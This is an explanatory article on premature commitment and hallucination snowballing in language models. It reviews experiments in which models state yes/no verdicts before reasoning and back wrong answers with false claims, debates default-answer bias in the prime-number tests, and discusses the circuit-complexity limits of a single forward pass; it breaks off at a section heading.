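# Premature commitment: when a language model states an answer before computing it

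## How a model can state an answer before working it out

A large language model is a computer program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Chat assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on such models. They produce text in order, so a reply that opens with "Yes" or "No" gives an answer before any reasoning. If the question needed reasoning, the model may have fixed its answer before doing the computation that the answer depends on. This is called premature commitment. After a wrong answer of this kind, the model often gives a fluent and specific explanation that supports it with further false statements, some of which the same model rejects when a user asks about them separately. *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball* (Zhang, Press and colleagues, 2024) calls this hallucination snowballing. A hallucination is a false statement that a model presents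 as fact.

### Text, one token at a time

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are words or parts of words. In English most tokens are whole words, but words in other languages break into more pieces. *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026), a standard textbook, counts 27 tokens in a twelve-word German sentence.

Given some text, which engineers call the context, the model assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. In the textbook's illustration the context is "So long and thanks for", and the model gives "all" a probability of 0.44 and "the" 0.33. A simple procedure then picks one token, either by a random draw weighted by the probabilities or by always taking the likeliest (greedy decoding). Suppose it picks "all". The program adds "all" to the end of the context and runs the model again on the longer text, and now "the" has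 a probability of 0.77. In symbols, if the tokens so far are x₁ to xₙ, the model first supplies

p(xₙ₊₁ | x₁, …, xₙ)

and, after the procedure has picked xₙ₊₁,

p(xₙ₊₂ | x₁, …, xₙ, xₙ₊₁).

The new token has moved to the right of the bar. From there it influences every later prediction, along with whatever the user typed.

This procedure never deletes a token. A model can write "Sorry, that was wrong" two sentences later, but the wrong word stays in the text, and the correction can only be added after it. Models that generate strictly from left to right are the most common kind in use.

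A language model answers questions by the same prediction. Developers train models on very large amounts of text in which answers follow questions, then train them further on instructions paired with suitable responses. The most likely next token after "Who wrote The Origin of Species?" is "Charles", and the most likely token after that is "Darwin". "Yes" and "No" are likely first tokens after a yes-or-no question because people commonly give their answer before their reasons. The verdict token is the token that first states the answer, such as "Yes", "No" or the letter of a multiple-choice option.

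### Why the computation per token is bounded

Most large language models are transformers, a type of neural network built as a stack of layers. The network first turns each token into a vector, i.e., a long list of numbers, which also encodes the token's position. The vectors then travel up through the layers. Each layer has two parts. In the attention part, every position collects information from itself and from earlier positions, giving more weight to some than to others. In the feed-forward part, a small network transforms the vector at each position separately. If h stands for the vectors entering a layer, the layer computes

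h′ = h + Attention(h), and then h″ = h′ + FeedForward(h′),

and passes h″ to the layer above. After the top layer, an output step converts the vector at the last position into probabilities for the next token. One such trip through all the layers is a forward pass.

Engineers fix the number of layers when they design the model. "Is 4 an even number?" and "Is 10733 a prime number?" each pass through the same layers once before the first token of the reply appears, and the model cannot repeat the layers for the harder question. A longer prompt adds computation because there are more positions to process, but the model processes them in parallel. *Ceiling of a Task* (He, Fan and colleagues, 2026) describes the effect as a wider circuit of the same depth.

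The relevant quantity is serial depth, the number of computing steps that must run one after another because each needs the previous result. This can be smaller than the total number of steps. Adding eight numbers takes seven additions but only three rounds, of four, two and one, because the additions within a round can run at the same time. Iterated squaring is different. It squares a number, keeps the remainder after division by some fixed number, then does the same to that remainder, perhaps a thousand times. Each squaring needs the result of the last, so extra processors do not obviously help. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024) uses iterated squaring as one of its test tasks for this reason.

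*Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) calculates upper bounds on the serial depth of a forward pass in Google's Gemma 3 models, counting a single addition or multiplication as one step. For the version with 27 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets), the bound is 11,322 + 20 log₂ T steps on a text of T tokens, or 11,662 at the longest text the model accepts. Doubling the length of the text therefore adds only 20 steps. These steps are very small. Multiplying two lists of several thousand numbers and summing the products, which a network does constantly, takes more than a dozen of them. A trained model may also use far fewer steps than the bound on a given question.

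### Writing the steps down

Within a forward pass, results move only from lower layers to higher ones. If a layer near the top works out an intermediate result, the layers below it have already run and cannot use it. The model can get around this by writing the result as a token, which enters at the bottom layer on the next pass, so all the layers can work on it. Generating a hundred tokens takes a hundred passes, and each can build on what the earlier ones wrote. According to Li and colleagues, the number of layers limits the number of serial steps when there are no intermediate tokens, but with T intermediate tokens the number of steps can rise to T.

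A chain of thought is intermediate reasoning that a model writes out, normally before its answer. Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, showed that large models would produce one if the prompt contained a few worked examples. In the paper's illustration, a cafeteria has 23 apples, uses 20 for lunch and buys 6 more. The model answered 27 when the example answers gave only a number, but when they showed the working, it wrote that 23 − 20 = 3 and 3 + 6 = 9, and answered 9. One practical advantage, according to Wei and colleagues, is that a model can use more computation on a problem with more steps. Developers have since trained "reasoning models" to write a long chain of thought before their visible reply.

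Wei and colleagues also remarked that in earlier work explanations had typically come after the final answer. A reasoning-first reply and an answer-first reply can contain the same sentences, so the difference in order is easy to overlook. In a reasoning-first reply, the forward pass that produces the verdict token can draw on all the written steps. In an answer-first reply, the model still writes out steps and gains a forward pass with each token, but the verdict is already in the text. The added computation can shape the explanation but cannot change the verdict unless the model explicitly retracts it.

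### A worked example: is 10733 prime?

In the spring of 2023, Zhang and colleagues asked GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, whether 10733 is prime. GPT-4 first answered "No" and then said that the number factors into 3 × 3577.

Both parts are false. The number 10733 is prime, and 3 × 3577 is 10731. The digits of 10733 add up to 14, so it isn't divisible by 3. Dividing it by 3 gives 3577.67, and the proposed factor 3577 is that quotient with the fraction dropped. When the researchers asked GPT-4 in a separate session whether 10733 is divisible by 3, it correctly answered that it is not.

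Checking by hand whether 10733 is prime is tedious but straightforward. If a whole number is not prime, it has a prime factor no larger than its square root. The square root of 10733 is about 103.6, so only the 27 primes from 2 to 103 need to be tried. The remainders, in order, are 1, 2, 3, 2, 8, 8, 6, 17, 15, 3, 7, 3, 32, 26, 17, 27, 54, 58, 13, 12, 2, 68, 26, 53, 63, 27 and 21. None is zero, so the number is prime. Justifying "Yes" by this method requires all 27 divisions to leave a remainder, whereas a single division with no remainder would be enough to justify "No".

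Each of these divisions takes several steps. When dividing 10733 by 7 on paper, 7 into 10 leaves 3, then 7 into 37 leaves 2, 7 into 23 leaves 2, and 7 into 23 again leaves 2. Each step after the first needs the remainder from the one before. But the 27 divisions do not depend on one another, so a machine with room for all of them could do them at the same time.

When GPT-4 produced the word "No", it had written down none of this, and its context held nothing relevant to the answer except the question. Any arithmetic behind the answer had to take place within the forward pass that produced that first token. GPT-4 wrote the factorization several tokens later, when "No" was already in its context, so the written factorization could not have helped it reach that answer. If it had reasoned first, it would have written out the remainders before answering. Producing the answer would then have been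 much easier, because it would only have required checking 27 written numbers for a zero.

### The explanation in five premises

The account of what went wrong with 10733 is meant to cover many other questions, and it can be set out as follows.

1. The model states its verdict first.
2. The question needs more computation than one forward pass provides.
3. So the verdict is often wrong.
4. The verdict stays in the context, and the model continues in agreement with it.
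5. The model therefore asserts things it would otherwise reject.

Premises 1 and 2 correspond to two properties of a question that, according to Zhang and colleagues, should make snowballing likely. A question has "initial committal" if it leads the model to answer before explaining, as many yes/no questions do. It is "inherently sequential" if a transformer cannot find the answer in a single step of generation. For this second property, they rely on results from complexity theory, the mathematical study of how much computation problems require.

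The step to premise 3 is less strict than it seems. If the model answers before doing all the computation the answer needs, its answer is at best a partly informed guess, but a guess between Yes and No can still be right. Zhang and colleagues infer only that the model will "sometimes" commit to a wrong answer. How often it does so depends on what the guess is based on, for example whether the model favors one of the two words for a whole class of questions.

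Premise 4 combines a fact about the procedure with a claim about the model's habits. The verdict stays in the context because of how generation works, but nothing in that process requires the model to agree with it, since a retraction would be just as easy to append. Zhang and colleagues trace the habit of agreeing to the training text. People make and correct mistakes while drafting, but they publish the finished version without its revision history. The training text therefore contains few wrong answers followed by a retraction and many answers followed by supporting reasons. The wording of a reply can also narrow the options for what comes next. After the words "it can be factored into", the next thing has to be a set of numbers, and for a prime any factorization that would support the verdict is false.

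The word "otherwise" makes premise 5 a causal claim: without the earlier verdict, the model would not have made the false statement. The researchers tested this by presenting the statement on its own in a new session, with no earlier verdict. GPT-4's answer about divisibility by 3 is one result of this test, and across the study GPT-4 rejected most of its own false claims.

The term premature commitment covers premises 1 to 3, and snowballing covers 4 and 5. Either can happen without the other. A model may commit too early and then give no explanation, or correct itself in the next sentence. Snowballing can also start from a false statement in the middle of a chain of thought, before the model has given any answer.

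### Lack of knowledge and exposure bias

In the case of 10733, GPT-4 could supply the fact that refutes its explanation. When asked separately, it correctly said that 3 does not divide the number. This differs from the usual explanation for hallucination, which is that the model lacks the relevant fact. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) argues that training and evaluation reward guessing over admitting uncertainty, so a model without the fact produces something plausible instead.

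Exposure bias is more closely related. Ranzato, Chopra and colleagues (2015), in *Sequence Level Training with Recurrent Neural Networks*, used the term for a mismatch between training and use. During training, a model predicts each word from correct text, but in use it continues from its own output, including any errors, so mistakes may accumulate. Zhang and colleagues think snowballing is probably a result of exposure bias, but the five premises are more specific. According to these premises, the first error occurs because the model gives a verdict before doing the necessary computation, and the model would reject the later errors if it met them on their own.

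## The 2023 experiments on false answers and false explanations

In April and May 2023, Zhang and colleagues put 1,500 questions, including the one about 10733, to GPT-4 and GPT-3.5, the OpenAI model that then ran ChatGPT. They later added Meta's LLaMA-2-70B-chat. The experiments tested whether models state their answer first, and whether they then support a wrong answer with claims they reject elsewhere. The models also had very high error rates, which are harder to interpret because every question in a set had the same correct answer.

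### Three sets of 500 questions

The first set contains questions about whether a number is prime. The researchers picked 500 primes at random between 1,000 and 20,000, so the correct answer is always Yes.

The second set consists of questions about whether any US senator ever represented a given state and had attended a given college. The researchers chose twelve colleges, leaving out the ones that members of Congress most often attended, and paired them with the states. They then removed by hand every pair for which such a senator exists, so the correct answer is always No.

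Each question in the third set lists twelve one-way flights among fourteen cities, named by letters, and asks whether a series of flights leads from one city to another. Every question uses the same map with the letters reshuffled. The map has two separate halves, and in each half a starting city has flights to two others, each of which has flights to two more. The trip always runs from the starting city of one half to a final city in the other, so the correct answer is again No. In the paper's example, the trip is from B to E. The only flight to E leaves from H, the only flight to H leaves from N, and no flight goes to N.

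Zhang and colleagues gave all the questions in each set the same correct answer, so that a wrong answer would need a specific claim to support it. A model that calls 9677 composite (not prime) has to offer factors, which readers can check by multiplying. GPT-4 offered 13 × 745, which is 9685. A model that wrongly calls a number prime leaves much less to check, because it only has to say that the number has no factors.

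### Checking the false claims in a new session

The researchers asked each question without giving worked examples or saying whether the answer or the reasoning should come first. They used greedy decoding and took the verdict from the first word of the reply, reading the reply themselves if it didn't begin with Yes or No. The models gave a justification for every wrong verdict.

The researchers next extracted the false claim from each justification. For the questions about primes and senators, GPT-3.5 listed the proposed factors or the senator's name, and the researchers found no mistakes in the 30 extractions they checked for each set. For the flight questions, they picked out the nonexistent flight in each route by hand. In one route, GPT-4 listed four real flights and one invented flight, which went from a final city in one half of the map to the starting city of the other.

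The researchers then asked the same model about the claim in a new session, and counted it as a snowballed hallucination only if the model rejected it there. GPT-4 had said that 9791 is 13 × 751, but in the new session it answered No when asked whether 9791 is divisible by 13, and No again for 751. For a senator, the researchers asked one question about the state and one about the college. GPT-4 had said that Willis Smith, a real senator from North Carolina, graduated from Dartmouth College. It repeated this in the new session, so the researchers did not count the error.

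### Results in 2023 and 2024

GPT-4's first token was Yes or No in 95.67% of replies, and GPT-3.5's in 98.40%. Most of the other replies gave the answer within a few tokens, for example by opening with "There is no record of". LLaMA-2 also often answered within the first few tokens. So for questions of this kind, the first premise, that models answer before writing any reasoning, was true of all three models.

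The table shows the share of verdicts in each set that were wrong. It also shows the share of the false claims following those wrong verdicts that the model rejected in a new session. The last two rows come from a rerun in March 2024, after OpenAI had updated both its models.

| Model | Wrong: primes | Wrong: senators | Wrong: flights | Rejected: primes | Rejected: senators | Rejected: flights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
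| GPT-3.5 (2023) | 67.8% | 30.6% | 82.0% | 36.9% | 68.6% | 96.6% |
| GPT-4 (2023) | 74.8% | 87.0% | 88.4% | 92.5% | 74.3% | 94.3% |
| LLaMA-2-70B-chat | 49.6% | 53.0% | 97.4% | 86.7% | 97.0% | 97.3% |
| GPT-3.5 (March 2024) | 94.6% | 74.2% | 97.0% | 99.4% | 77.1% | 95.7% |
| GPT-4 (March 2024) | 98.8% | 52.6% | 76.2% | 96.8% | 90.1% | 93.4% |

Averaged over the three sets, GPT-3.5 was wrong on 60% of the questions, GPT-4 on 83% and LLaMA-2 on 67%. The models rejected 67%, 87% and 94% of their own false claims respectively. For GPT-4 this amounts to 1,086 replies out of 1,500 in which it supported a wrong verdict with a claim that it rejected when asked separately. (The paper's counts for GPT-3.5 and the senators do not match its percentages. Going by the counts, GPT-3.5's average rejection rate would be about 66% in 2023 and 98% in 2024.)

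Zhang and colleagues write that the rerun still supports their conclusions, and the averages remain high, but the individual figures changed a great deal. GPT-3.5's error rate on the senators rose from 31% to 74%, while GPT-4's fell from 87% to 53%. On the primes, GPT-4's error rate rose from three in four to 494 out of 500.

### Changing how the model picks its words

Under greedy decoding, a model that gives "No" a slightly higher probability than "Yes" outputs "No" every time. Random sampling sometimes produces "Yes" instead, and a number called the temperature affects how often. If the model gives token i the probability pᵢ, then at temperature t the program samples it with a probability proportional to pᵢ^(1/t). Low temperatures favor the most likely token, and a temperature of 0 is the same as greedy decoding. Zhang and colleagues tried temperatures of 0.6 and 0.9. GPT-4's average error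 rate stayed between 81% and 84%, GPT-3.5's between 58% and 61%, and LLaMA-2's between 66% and 71%. The share of false claims that the models rejected also hardly changed.

The researchers also tried beam search, which develops several continuations side by side, in this case ten, and keeps those with the highest overall probability. In principle this could undo a wrong opening verdict, because a reply that starts with one may become less probable as its explanation goes wrong, and a reply with a better opening could then overtake it. OpenAI's models did not offer beam search, so the researchers tested it only on LLaMA-2. The error rate fell from 49.6% to 35.2% on the primes and from 97.4% to 91.8% on the flights, but rose from 53.0% to 73.0% on the senators, leaving the average unchanged at 66.67%.

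LLaMA-2 said "Yes" more often on both the prime and the senator questions. "Yes" is right for every prime question and wrong for every senator question, so the gain on one set and the loss on the other could have the same cause. Neither is evidence that LLaMA-2 had become better or worse at finding the answer.

### "Let's think step by step"

Adding "Let's think step by step" to the question made a much larger difference. This sentence usually leads a model to write a chain of thought before its answer. The error rates changed as follows:

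| Model | Primes | Senators | Flights |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 67.8% → 0.4% | 30.6% → 0% | 82.0% → 27.8% |
| GPT-4 | 74.8% → 7.4% | 87.0% → 0% | 88.4% → 4.2% |
| LLaMA-2-70B-chat | 49.6% → 73.4% | 53.0% → 40.0% | 97.4% → 87.2% |

The two OpenAI models made far fewer errors when they reasoned first, as the explanation in five premises would predict. LLaMA-2 improved on two sets but got worse on the primes, and its average did not change.

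Errors inside a chain of thought could also snowball. On one flight question, GPT-3.5 listed three onward flights from a city that had two, then used the nonexistent third one to continue the route. In a new session, it answered that this flight did not exist. GPT-4 made only 58 errors with step-by-step prompting, but it later rejected the supporting claim in 55 of them. Zhang and colleagues also found that some of the correct answers came with invalid reasoning.

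The 2024 version of the paper then made the questions harder by joining three into one. A model had to say, for instance, whether any of three numbers was not prime, or which of three states had ever had a senator from a given university. Even with "Let's think step by step", GPT-3.5 was now wrong on 60% of the questions on average and GPT-4 on 57%. Three questions give a model three chances to go wrong, but this explains only part of the increase. If GPT-4 had a 7.4% chance of error on each number and the errors were independent, it would fail on about 21% of the triples. It failed on 70%. Zhang and colleagues read the replies and found the old problem again, with the models committing to answers too early. (The sample question they print contains 2171, which is 13 × 167 and so not prime. They had meant to use only primes.)

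### What a single correct answer hides

A default answer is the answer a model tends to give to a type of question regardless of the case. A model that calls every number between 1,000 and 20,000 composite would get every question in the prime set wrong. If the researchers had chosen 500 composite numbers instead, the same model would have had a perfect score without doing any more computation.

To tell a default from a computed answer, one needs two quantities. Let y₁ be the share of "Yes" verdicts when Yes is correct, and y₀ the share of "Yes" verdicts when No is correct. On a balanced set, with as many questions of one kind as of the other,

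accuracy = ½ + ½(y₁ − y₀).

If the verdict does not depend on the case, y₁ equals y₀ and the accuracy is 50%, whichever answer the model prefers. The prime set measures only y₁, and the senator and flight sets measure only y₀. None of the three sets can therefore measure the difference between y₁ and y₀, and only that difference depends on working out the answer.

GPT-4's average error rate of 83% is a sign of default answers. Random guessing on yes/no questions would give an error rate of about 50%, and over 500 questions chance would rarely move that figure by more than four or five percentage points. Failing to compute the answer should, by itself, also leave a model near 50%, so something must have pushed GPT-4 toward the wrong answer. It seems to have had a separate default for each type of question, since it mostly answered "No" about primes and "Yes" about senators and flights.

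For primes, the default answer of "not prime" is a sensible guess. There are 2,094 primes between 1,000 and 20,000, about 11% of the whole numbers in that range. Numbers that end in an even digit or in 5 are obviously composite, but only about 28% of the rest are prime, so "not prime" is still right about 72% of the time. Even after 2, 3, 5 and 7 are ruled out as factors, a number in this range is slightly more likely to be composite than prime. It becomes more likely to be prime only when 11 is ruled out as well. A model that guessed sensibly after a little arithmetic could therefore fail on almost every question in the set.

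Ravichander, Ghela and colleagues (2025) included the same three sets in *HALoGEN*, a larger collection of tests, and gave them to 14 models. They kept the same correct answer for every question in a set, and for the primes they told the models to begin with yes or no. GPT-4 was wrong on 86% of the questions. RedPajama 3B, the smallest model, had the lowest error rate, 39%, and was the only one to do better than chance. It was otherwise much less reliable than GPT-4. In short biographies, 68% of the facts it gave were false, compared with 13% for GPT-4. RedPajama 3B is unlikely to have been the best of the 14 at testing primes and searching flight maps, and different default answers would explain its score more easily.

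All of this is compatible with premature commitment, because a model that gives its default answer to a question it has not worked out has still committed too early. The third premise in the previous section does not specify what the guess is based on. But the error rates do not measure how often early answers are wrong in general, and they do not support the finding in the first version of Zhang and colleagues' paper that GPT-4 did worse than GPT-3.5 on all three sets.

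### The dispute over GPT-4 and prime numbers

A public argument in the summer of 2023 involved the same weakness. *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) compared the March and June versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. One test asked whether a number is prime and told the model to think step by step. In the first version of this test, all 500 numbers were prime. GPT-4's accuracy fell from 97.6% in March to 2.4% in June, and articles such as Tom's Hardware's *Researchers Chart Alarming Decline in ChatGPT Response Quality* presented this as a collapse in quality. GPT-3.5's accuracy rose from 7.4% to 86.8%, according to Fortune (2023), which mistakenly described the test as asking about one number many times.

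Narayanan and Kapoor (2023), in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, pointed out that a test made up only of primes cannot distinguish worse arithmetic from a different guess. They added 500 composite numbers from the same range, each the product of two primes greater than 30, so that the last digit would not reveal the answer. The March version of GPT-4 also called nearly all of these numbers prime, while the June version called nearly everything composite. GPT-3.5 had switched in the opposite direction. They argued that all four versions were equally bad at the task and that only their default answer had changed.

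They also doubted that the models' written reasoning contributed to their answers. When asked whether 19997 is prime, the March version of GPT-4 listed all the primes it would need to try, stated without writing out any divisions that none of them divides the number, and concluded that it is prime.

Chen and colleagues then revised their test to use 500 primes from Zhang and colleagues' set and 500 composites drawn at random from the same range. They also ran the questions without the instruction to think step by step, which nearly repeats the original prime test but includes composites as well as primes.

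| Model | Primes only, step by step | Both kinds, step by step | Both kinds, direct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, March 2023 | 97.6% | 84.0% | 59.6% |
| GPT-4, June 2023 | 2.4% | 51.1% | 51.0% |
| GPT-3.5, March 2023 | 7.4% | 49.6% | 50.5% |
| GPT-3.5, June 2023 | 86.8% | 76.2% | 60.4% |

The June version of GPT-4 did not follow the instruction and gave only an answer. Its average reply fell from 638 characters to 4, and it called about 99% of the 1,000 numbers composite. Its accuracy was 51%, as one would expect on a balanced set from a model that gives the same answer almost every time.

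The choice of composites explains how GPT-4 could score 84% in March even though Narayanan and Kapoor found that the same version called almost everything prime. Chen and colleagues drew their composites at random, and about 67% of the composites in this range end in an even digit or in 5. Someone who rejected only numbers with those endings and called the rest prime would get all the primes and 67% of the composites right, or 84% overall. GPT-4 may have done more than this, but it could have reached the same score without doing so.

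GPT-4's written solutions support the same conclusion. Chen and colleagues show two composites that GPT-4 identified correctly, 16450 and 9175, and in both cases it found the factor 2 or 5. For 4323, it worked through a list of possible factors and wrote that 4323 / 3 is "1441 with a remainder" and that 4323 / 11 is "393 with a remainder". Both divisions are exact, so 3 and 11 are factors, but GPT-4 concluded that 4323 is prime.

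This casts doubt on one of Zhang and colleagues' most encouraging results. With "Let's think step by step", GPT-4's errors on their primes fell from 75% to 7%. The errors would have fallen in the same way if the prompt mainly changed the model's default answer from "composite" to "prime". On the balanced set, written steps did raise accuracy in March, from 59.6% to 84.0%, but much of that gain could come from reading last digits. Nobody in this dispute tested senator or flight questions with the opposite correct answer, so the size of the real improvement there is unknown.

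The last column of the table is better evidence for premature commitment than the original error rates. When the models answered directly, they scored between 50% and 60%, even though most of the composites were easy to recognize. Their answers contained very little information about whether the number was prime. The next section discusses whether a single forward pass could have done better.

Newer models have shown a related pattern on sets that mix primes and composites. *A Fragile Number Sense* (2025) included ordinary primes, Mersenne primes (primes of the form 2ᵖ − 1), and composite numbers of that form, such as 2¹¹ − 1 = 2047 = 23 × 89. The most common mistake was calling a large ordinary prime composite. Size made no difference for Mersenne primes, but the models often mistook composites of the same form for primes. Both kinds of error seem to depend on the kind of number being tested.

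### Does the recognition test have the same flaw?

Most questions in the second half of Zhang and colleagues' procedure also have the same correct answer. If a model has proposed a false factor, the right reply to "Is 9791 divisible by 13?" is always No. A model that said "No" to every such question would be counted as recognizing 100% of its false factors without dividing anything. It would also be right about most numbers, since only one in 13 is divisible by 13 and one in 751 by 751. Zhang and colleagues nevertheless take the high recognition rates to show that the model knows enough to see that its claim is wrong.

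The missing control would be easy to add by also asking GPT-4 whether 13 divides 9763, the actual product of the factors it gave for 9791 (13 × 751). A "Yes" for 9763 and a "No" for 9791 would show that GPT-4 can tell the two numbers apart. If it answered "No" both times, its answer about 9791 would be a default and would not support the claim that it "knew" better.

Other research gives some reason to expect such a default. Song, Yu and Yoon (2025), in *A Multifaceted Analysis of Negative Bias in Large Language Models*, tested GPT-4o and three smaller models on questions with both correct answers represented. They asked each question in two forms, once as a yes/no question and once as a choice between two statements with the same meanings. For each form they calculated

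Δ = accuracy when No is correct − accuracy when Yes is correct,

and they defined negative bias as half the difference between the yes/no Δ and the Δ for the choice between statements. This separates a preference for the word "No" from a belief that the statement is false. The bias was strongest on questions where the model lacked the relevant knowledge. A chain of thought tended to make it worse, while relevant background text or the option of answering "I don't know" generally reduced it.

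*Correcting Negative Bias in Large Language Models through Negative Attention Score Alignment* (2024) found that models leaned toward "No" in yes/no versions of complex reasoning problems. *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) found that rewording a neutral choice between A and B as a yes/no question raised the number of answers equivalent to "No" by 31% to 203% in English, depending on the model. Nearly all the models also answered "No" more often when the question was reversed, although a consistent model should have done so less often.

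These studies tested other models on other questions, so they cannot show what GPT-4 was doing in 2023. In the original data, however, GPT-3.5 rejected only 37% of its false factorizations when asked about them separately, so it did not say "No" to every question about division. It repeated the false claim in the other cases, so most of its errors on primes did not count as snowballing.

In the March 2024 rerun, GPT-3.5 misclassified 473 of the 500 primes as composite and then rejected its own factors in 470 of those cases. GPT-4 misclassified 494 and rejected its factors in 478. A model that answered "No" to nearly every question about a large number would produce the same results. The shift toward "No" that raised the error rate on the primes may therefore also explain why recognition rose on them from 2023 to 2024.

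The flight results are harder to explain by a default answer. All three models mostly said "Yes" when asked whether a trip was possible, but in a new session they said "No" between 94% and 97% of the time when asked about the invented flight. A default could account for this only if it changed from "Yes" to "No" between two questions about the same list. A simpler explanation is that the models checked the flight against the list in the context, which takes one comparison. That is likely but unproven, because the researchers did not report how the models answered about flights that were on the list.

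The senator test partly controls for a habit of answering "No", because the answer to the question about the state is usually "Yes". GPT-4 had named John P. Hale as a senator from New Hampshire who attended the University of Pennsylvania. In the new session it confirmed the state, rejected the university and named Bowdoin College instead. A habit of answering "No" would not have produced the name of the right college. But GPT-4's first reply had already said, correctly, that Hale graduated from Bowdoin. It had also said, falsely, that he later attended the University of Pennsylvania's law school, which made him fit the question.

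### Findings that do not depend on the correct answer

The choice of questions does not affect how often the models opened with a verdict. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 gave their answer in the first token more than 95% of the time, whatever the right answer was. The models also backed up wrong verdicts with specific false claims. GPT-4 did so after 1,251 wrong verdicts, and this finding holds whether the verdicts came from failed calculations or from a default.

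The flight questions provide the best evidence that a model can reject such a claim when the claim is presented alone. The evidence from the senator questions is weaker, and the evidence from the prime number questions is the weakest, which is unfortunate because numbers such as 10733 became the standard example. Rejecting a claim in a new session is also only indirect evidence about why the model originally made it, because the new question differs in wording and difficulty and no longer follows the model's earlier answer.

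A wrong initial answer did not always lead to a false explanation. Chen and colleagues found that the March version of GPT-3.5 tended to begin with "No" even when asked to think step by step. When asked whether 17077 is prime, it said "No", then reasoned its way to the correct conclusion that it is. Zhang and colleagues also saw GPT-4 admit an initial mistake and revise its answer in a few cases.

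A later study looked for snowballing in open-ended text, which has no yes/no verdict and so no default of this kind. *Reliability Scales Inversely* (2026) split long factual answers by Alibaba's Qwen3 models into single claims and marked each as supported or unsupported. It then divided how often an unsupported claim followed another unsupported claim by how often one followed a supported claim. This ratio rose from 1.28 to 2.85 as the models got larger.

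Part of this arises because a model that knows little about a topic will make many errors in a row, whether or not one causes the next. To control for this, the study repeated the calculation using only answers that contained at least one supported and one unsupported claim, so that the model knew something about the topic. The ratios fell to between 1.08 and 1.71 but stayed reliably above 1. Errors therefore cluster more than the control for topic would predict. However, some parts of a topic may still be harder than others, and the study did not test whether the models would reject the later claims if those claims were presented separately.

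## What a single forward pass can and cannot compute

On the balanced set of primes and composites, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 scored only 50% to 60% when they answered directly. According to the second premise of the explanation, this is because the question needs more computation than one forward pass provides. Zhang and colleagues took this premise from complexity theory and wrote that transformers "cannot" solve primality or graph connectivity in a single step. But the theorems they rely on concern inputs that grow without limit, while their questions involve four- or five-digit numbers and maps of fourteen cities.

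### Threshold circuits and the class TC⁰

Complexity theorists often compare transformers with circuits, which are networks of simple gates that turn input bits into an output bit. A threshold gate counts the ones among its inputs and compares the count with a fixed number k. One type outputs 1 if the count is at least k, and the other if it is at most k. *The Parallelism Tradeoff* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2022) gives the example of an "at most 3" gate, which outputs 0 on the input 110011 because that input has four ones. With m inputs, AND is the threshold gate "at least m" and OR is "at least 1".

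The depth of a circuit is the number of gates on the longest path from an input to the output. Gates at the same level can work at the same time, so depth is serial depth counted in gates. A single circuit accepts inputs of only one length, so theorists use a family of circuits, one for each length n. A problem is in TC⁰ if some family of threshold circuits solves it with a depth that does not grow with n and a number of gates that grows no faster than a fixed power of n. Theorists usually also require that a simple program can construct the circuit for any n, because otherwise the designer could build answers into the circuits.

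TC⁰ contains some problems that people would solve one step at a time, such as parity, which asks whether a string has an odd number of ones. The obvious method reads the bits in order and switches between "even" and "odd" at each one, which takes n serial steps for n bits. For four bits, a threshold circuit can instead test in parallel whether the string has at least one, at most one, at least three and at most three ones. A second level combines these results into "exactly one" and "exactly three", and a third level joins the two with an OR. Longer strings need more gates but still only three levels.

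### The log-precision theorem

Merrill and Sabharwal proved that TC⁰ circuits can compute anything a transformer computes in one forward pass. They assume that the number of layers is fixed and that each value inside the network has a number of bits proportional to log n, where n is the number of tokens. That is enough bits to identify any position in the text, but too few to fit all of a long text into one position's vector, so the work has to be spread over many positions in parallel. They call this a "parallelism tradeoff" because the parallelism that makes transformers efficient to train on large amounts of text also keeps their computation shallow.

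The theorem sets an upper limit. To conclude that transformers cannot solve some problem, one also has to know that the problem lies outside TC⁰. For graph connectivity, the argument uses a chain of classes, each containing the one before:

TC⁰ ⊆ NC¹ ⊆ L ⊆ NL ⊆ P

P contains the problems a computer can solve in a number of steps bounded by a power of the input length n. L contains those it can solve with memory proportional to log n, about enough to keep a few pointers into the input. NL is the same as L except that the computer may guess. NC¹ contains the problems that can be solved by circuits of two-input gates with depth proportional to log n.

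Connectivity is "complete" for L when the connections run both ways, meaning that a simple translation turns any problem in L into a connectivity question. A TC⁰ solution to connectivity would therefore give a TC⁰ solution to every problem in L. One-way connections, like the flights in the test, make the problem complete for the larger class NL. If TC⁰ is smaller than L, neither version is in TC⁰, and no fixed-depth transformer solves either one at every size in a single pass.

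Simplifying the graph does not remove the difficulty. *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason* (Ran-Milo, Alexander and colleagues, 2026) studies a task with two separate one-way chains, where the model must name the last point of the chain that contains a given starting point. If TC⁰ is smaller than NC¹, as the paper assumes, then for any fixed number of layers there is some chain length at which a model that answers immediately falls short of a perfect score by a constant margin, whatever its weights.

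Most complexity theorists believe both assumptions, but Ran-Milo and colleagues describe theirs as a conjecture, though that could change soon. In November 2026, AI systems proved several lower bounds that had been open for decades, including VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic analogue of P ≠ NP. In a blog post about those weeks, *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*, Aaronson (2026) expects a proof of P ≠ NP before long, but he does not list the separation of TC⁰ from L among the results.

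### The weaker case for primality

Zhang and colleagues make the same claim about primality with much less support. They note in a footnote that primality cannot be in TC⁰ unless it is also in L. This is true, but only because L contains all of TC⁰. To argue for a limit on transformers, they would need a reason to believe that primality is outside L. The completeness result gives such a reason for connectivity, but no comparable result seems to be known for primality.

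According to the footnote, if primality were in L, a computer could factor any number with very little memory. This confuses testing whether a number is prime with factoring it. A test can show that a number is composite without finding any of its factors, so a low-memory test would not automatically give a low-memory way to factor.

The familiar fast primality tests for long numbers look serial. Fermat's test, for example, raises some number to the power N − 1 and takes the remainder after division by N. Computers do this by repeated squaring, where each step needs the result of the previous one. Trial division is easy to do in parallel, but a 100-digit number can require more than 10⁴⁷ trial divisors, far more than a practical circuit could handle. There may still be a shallow method that nobody has found.

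### Written steps

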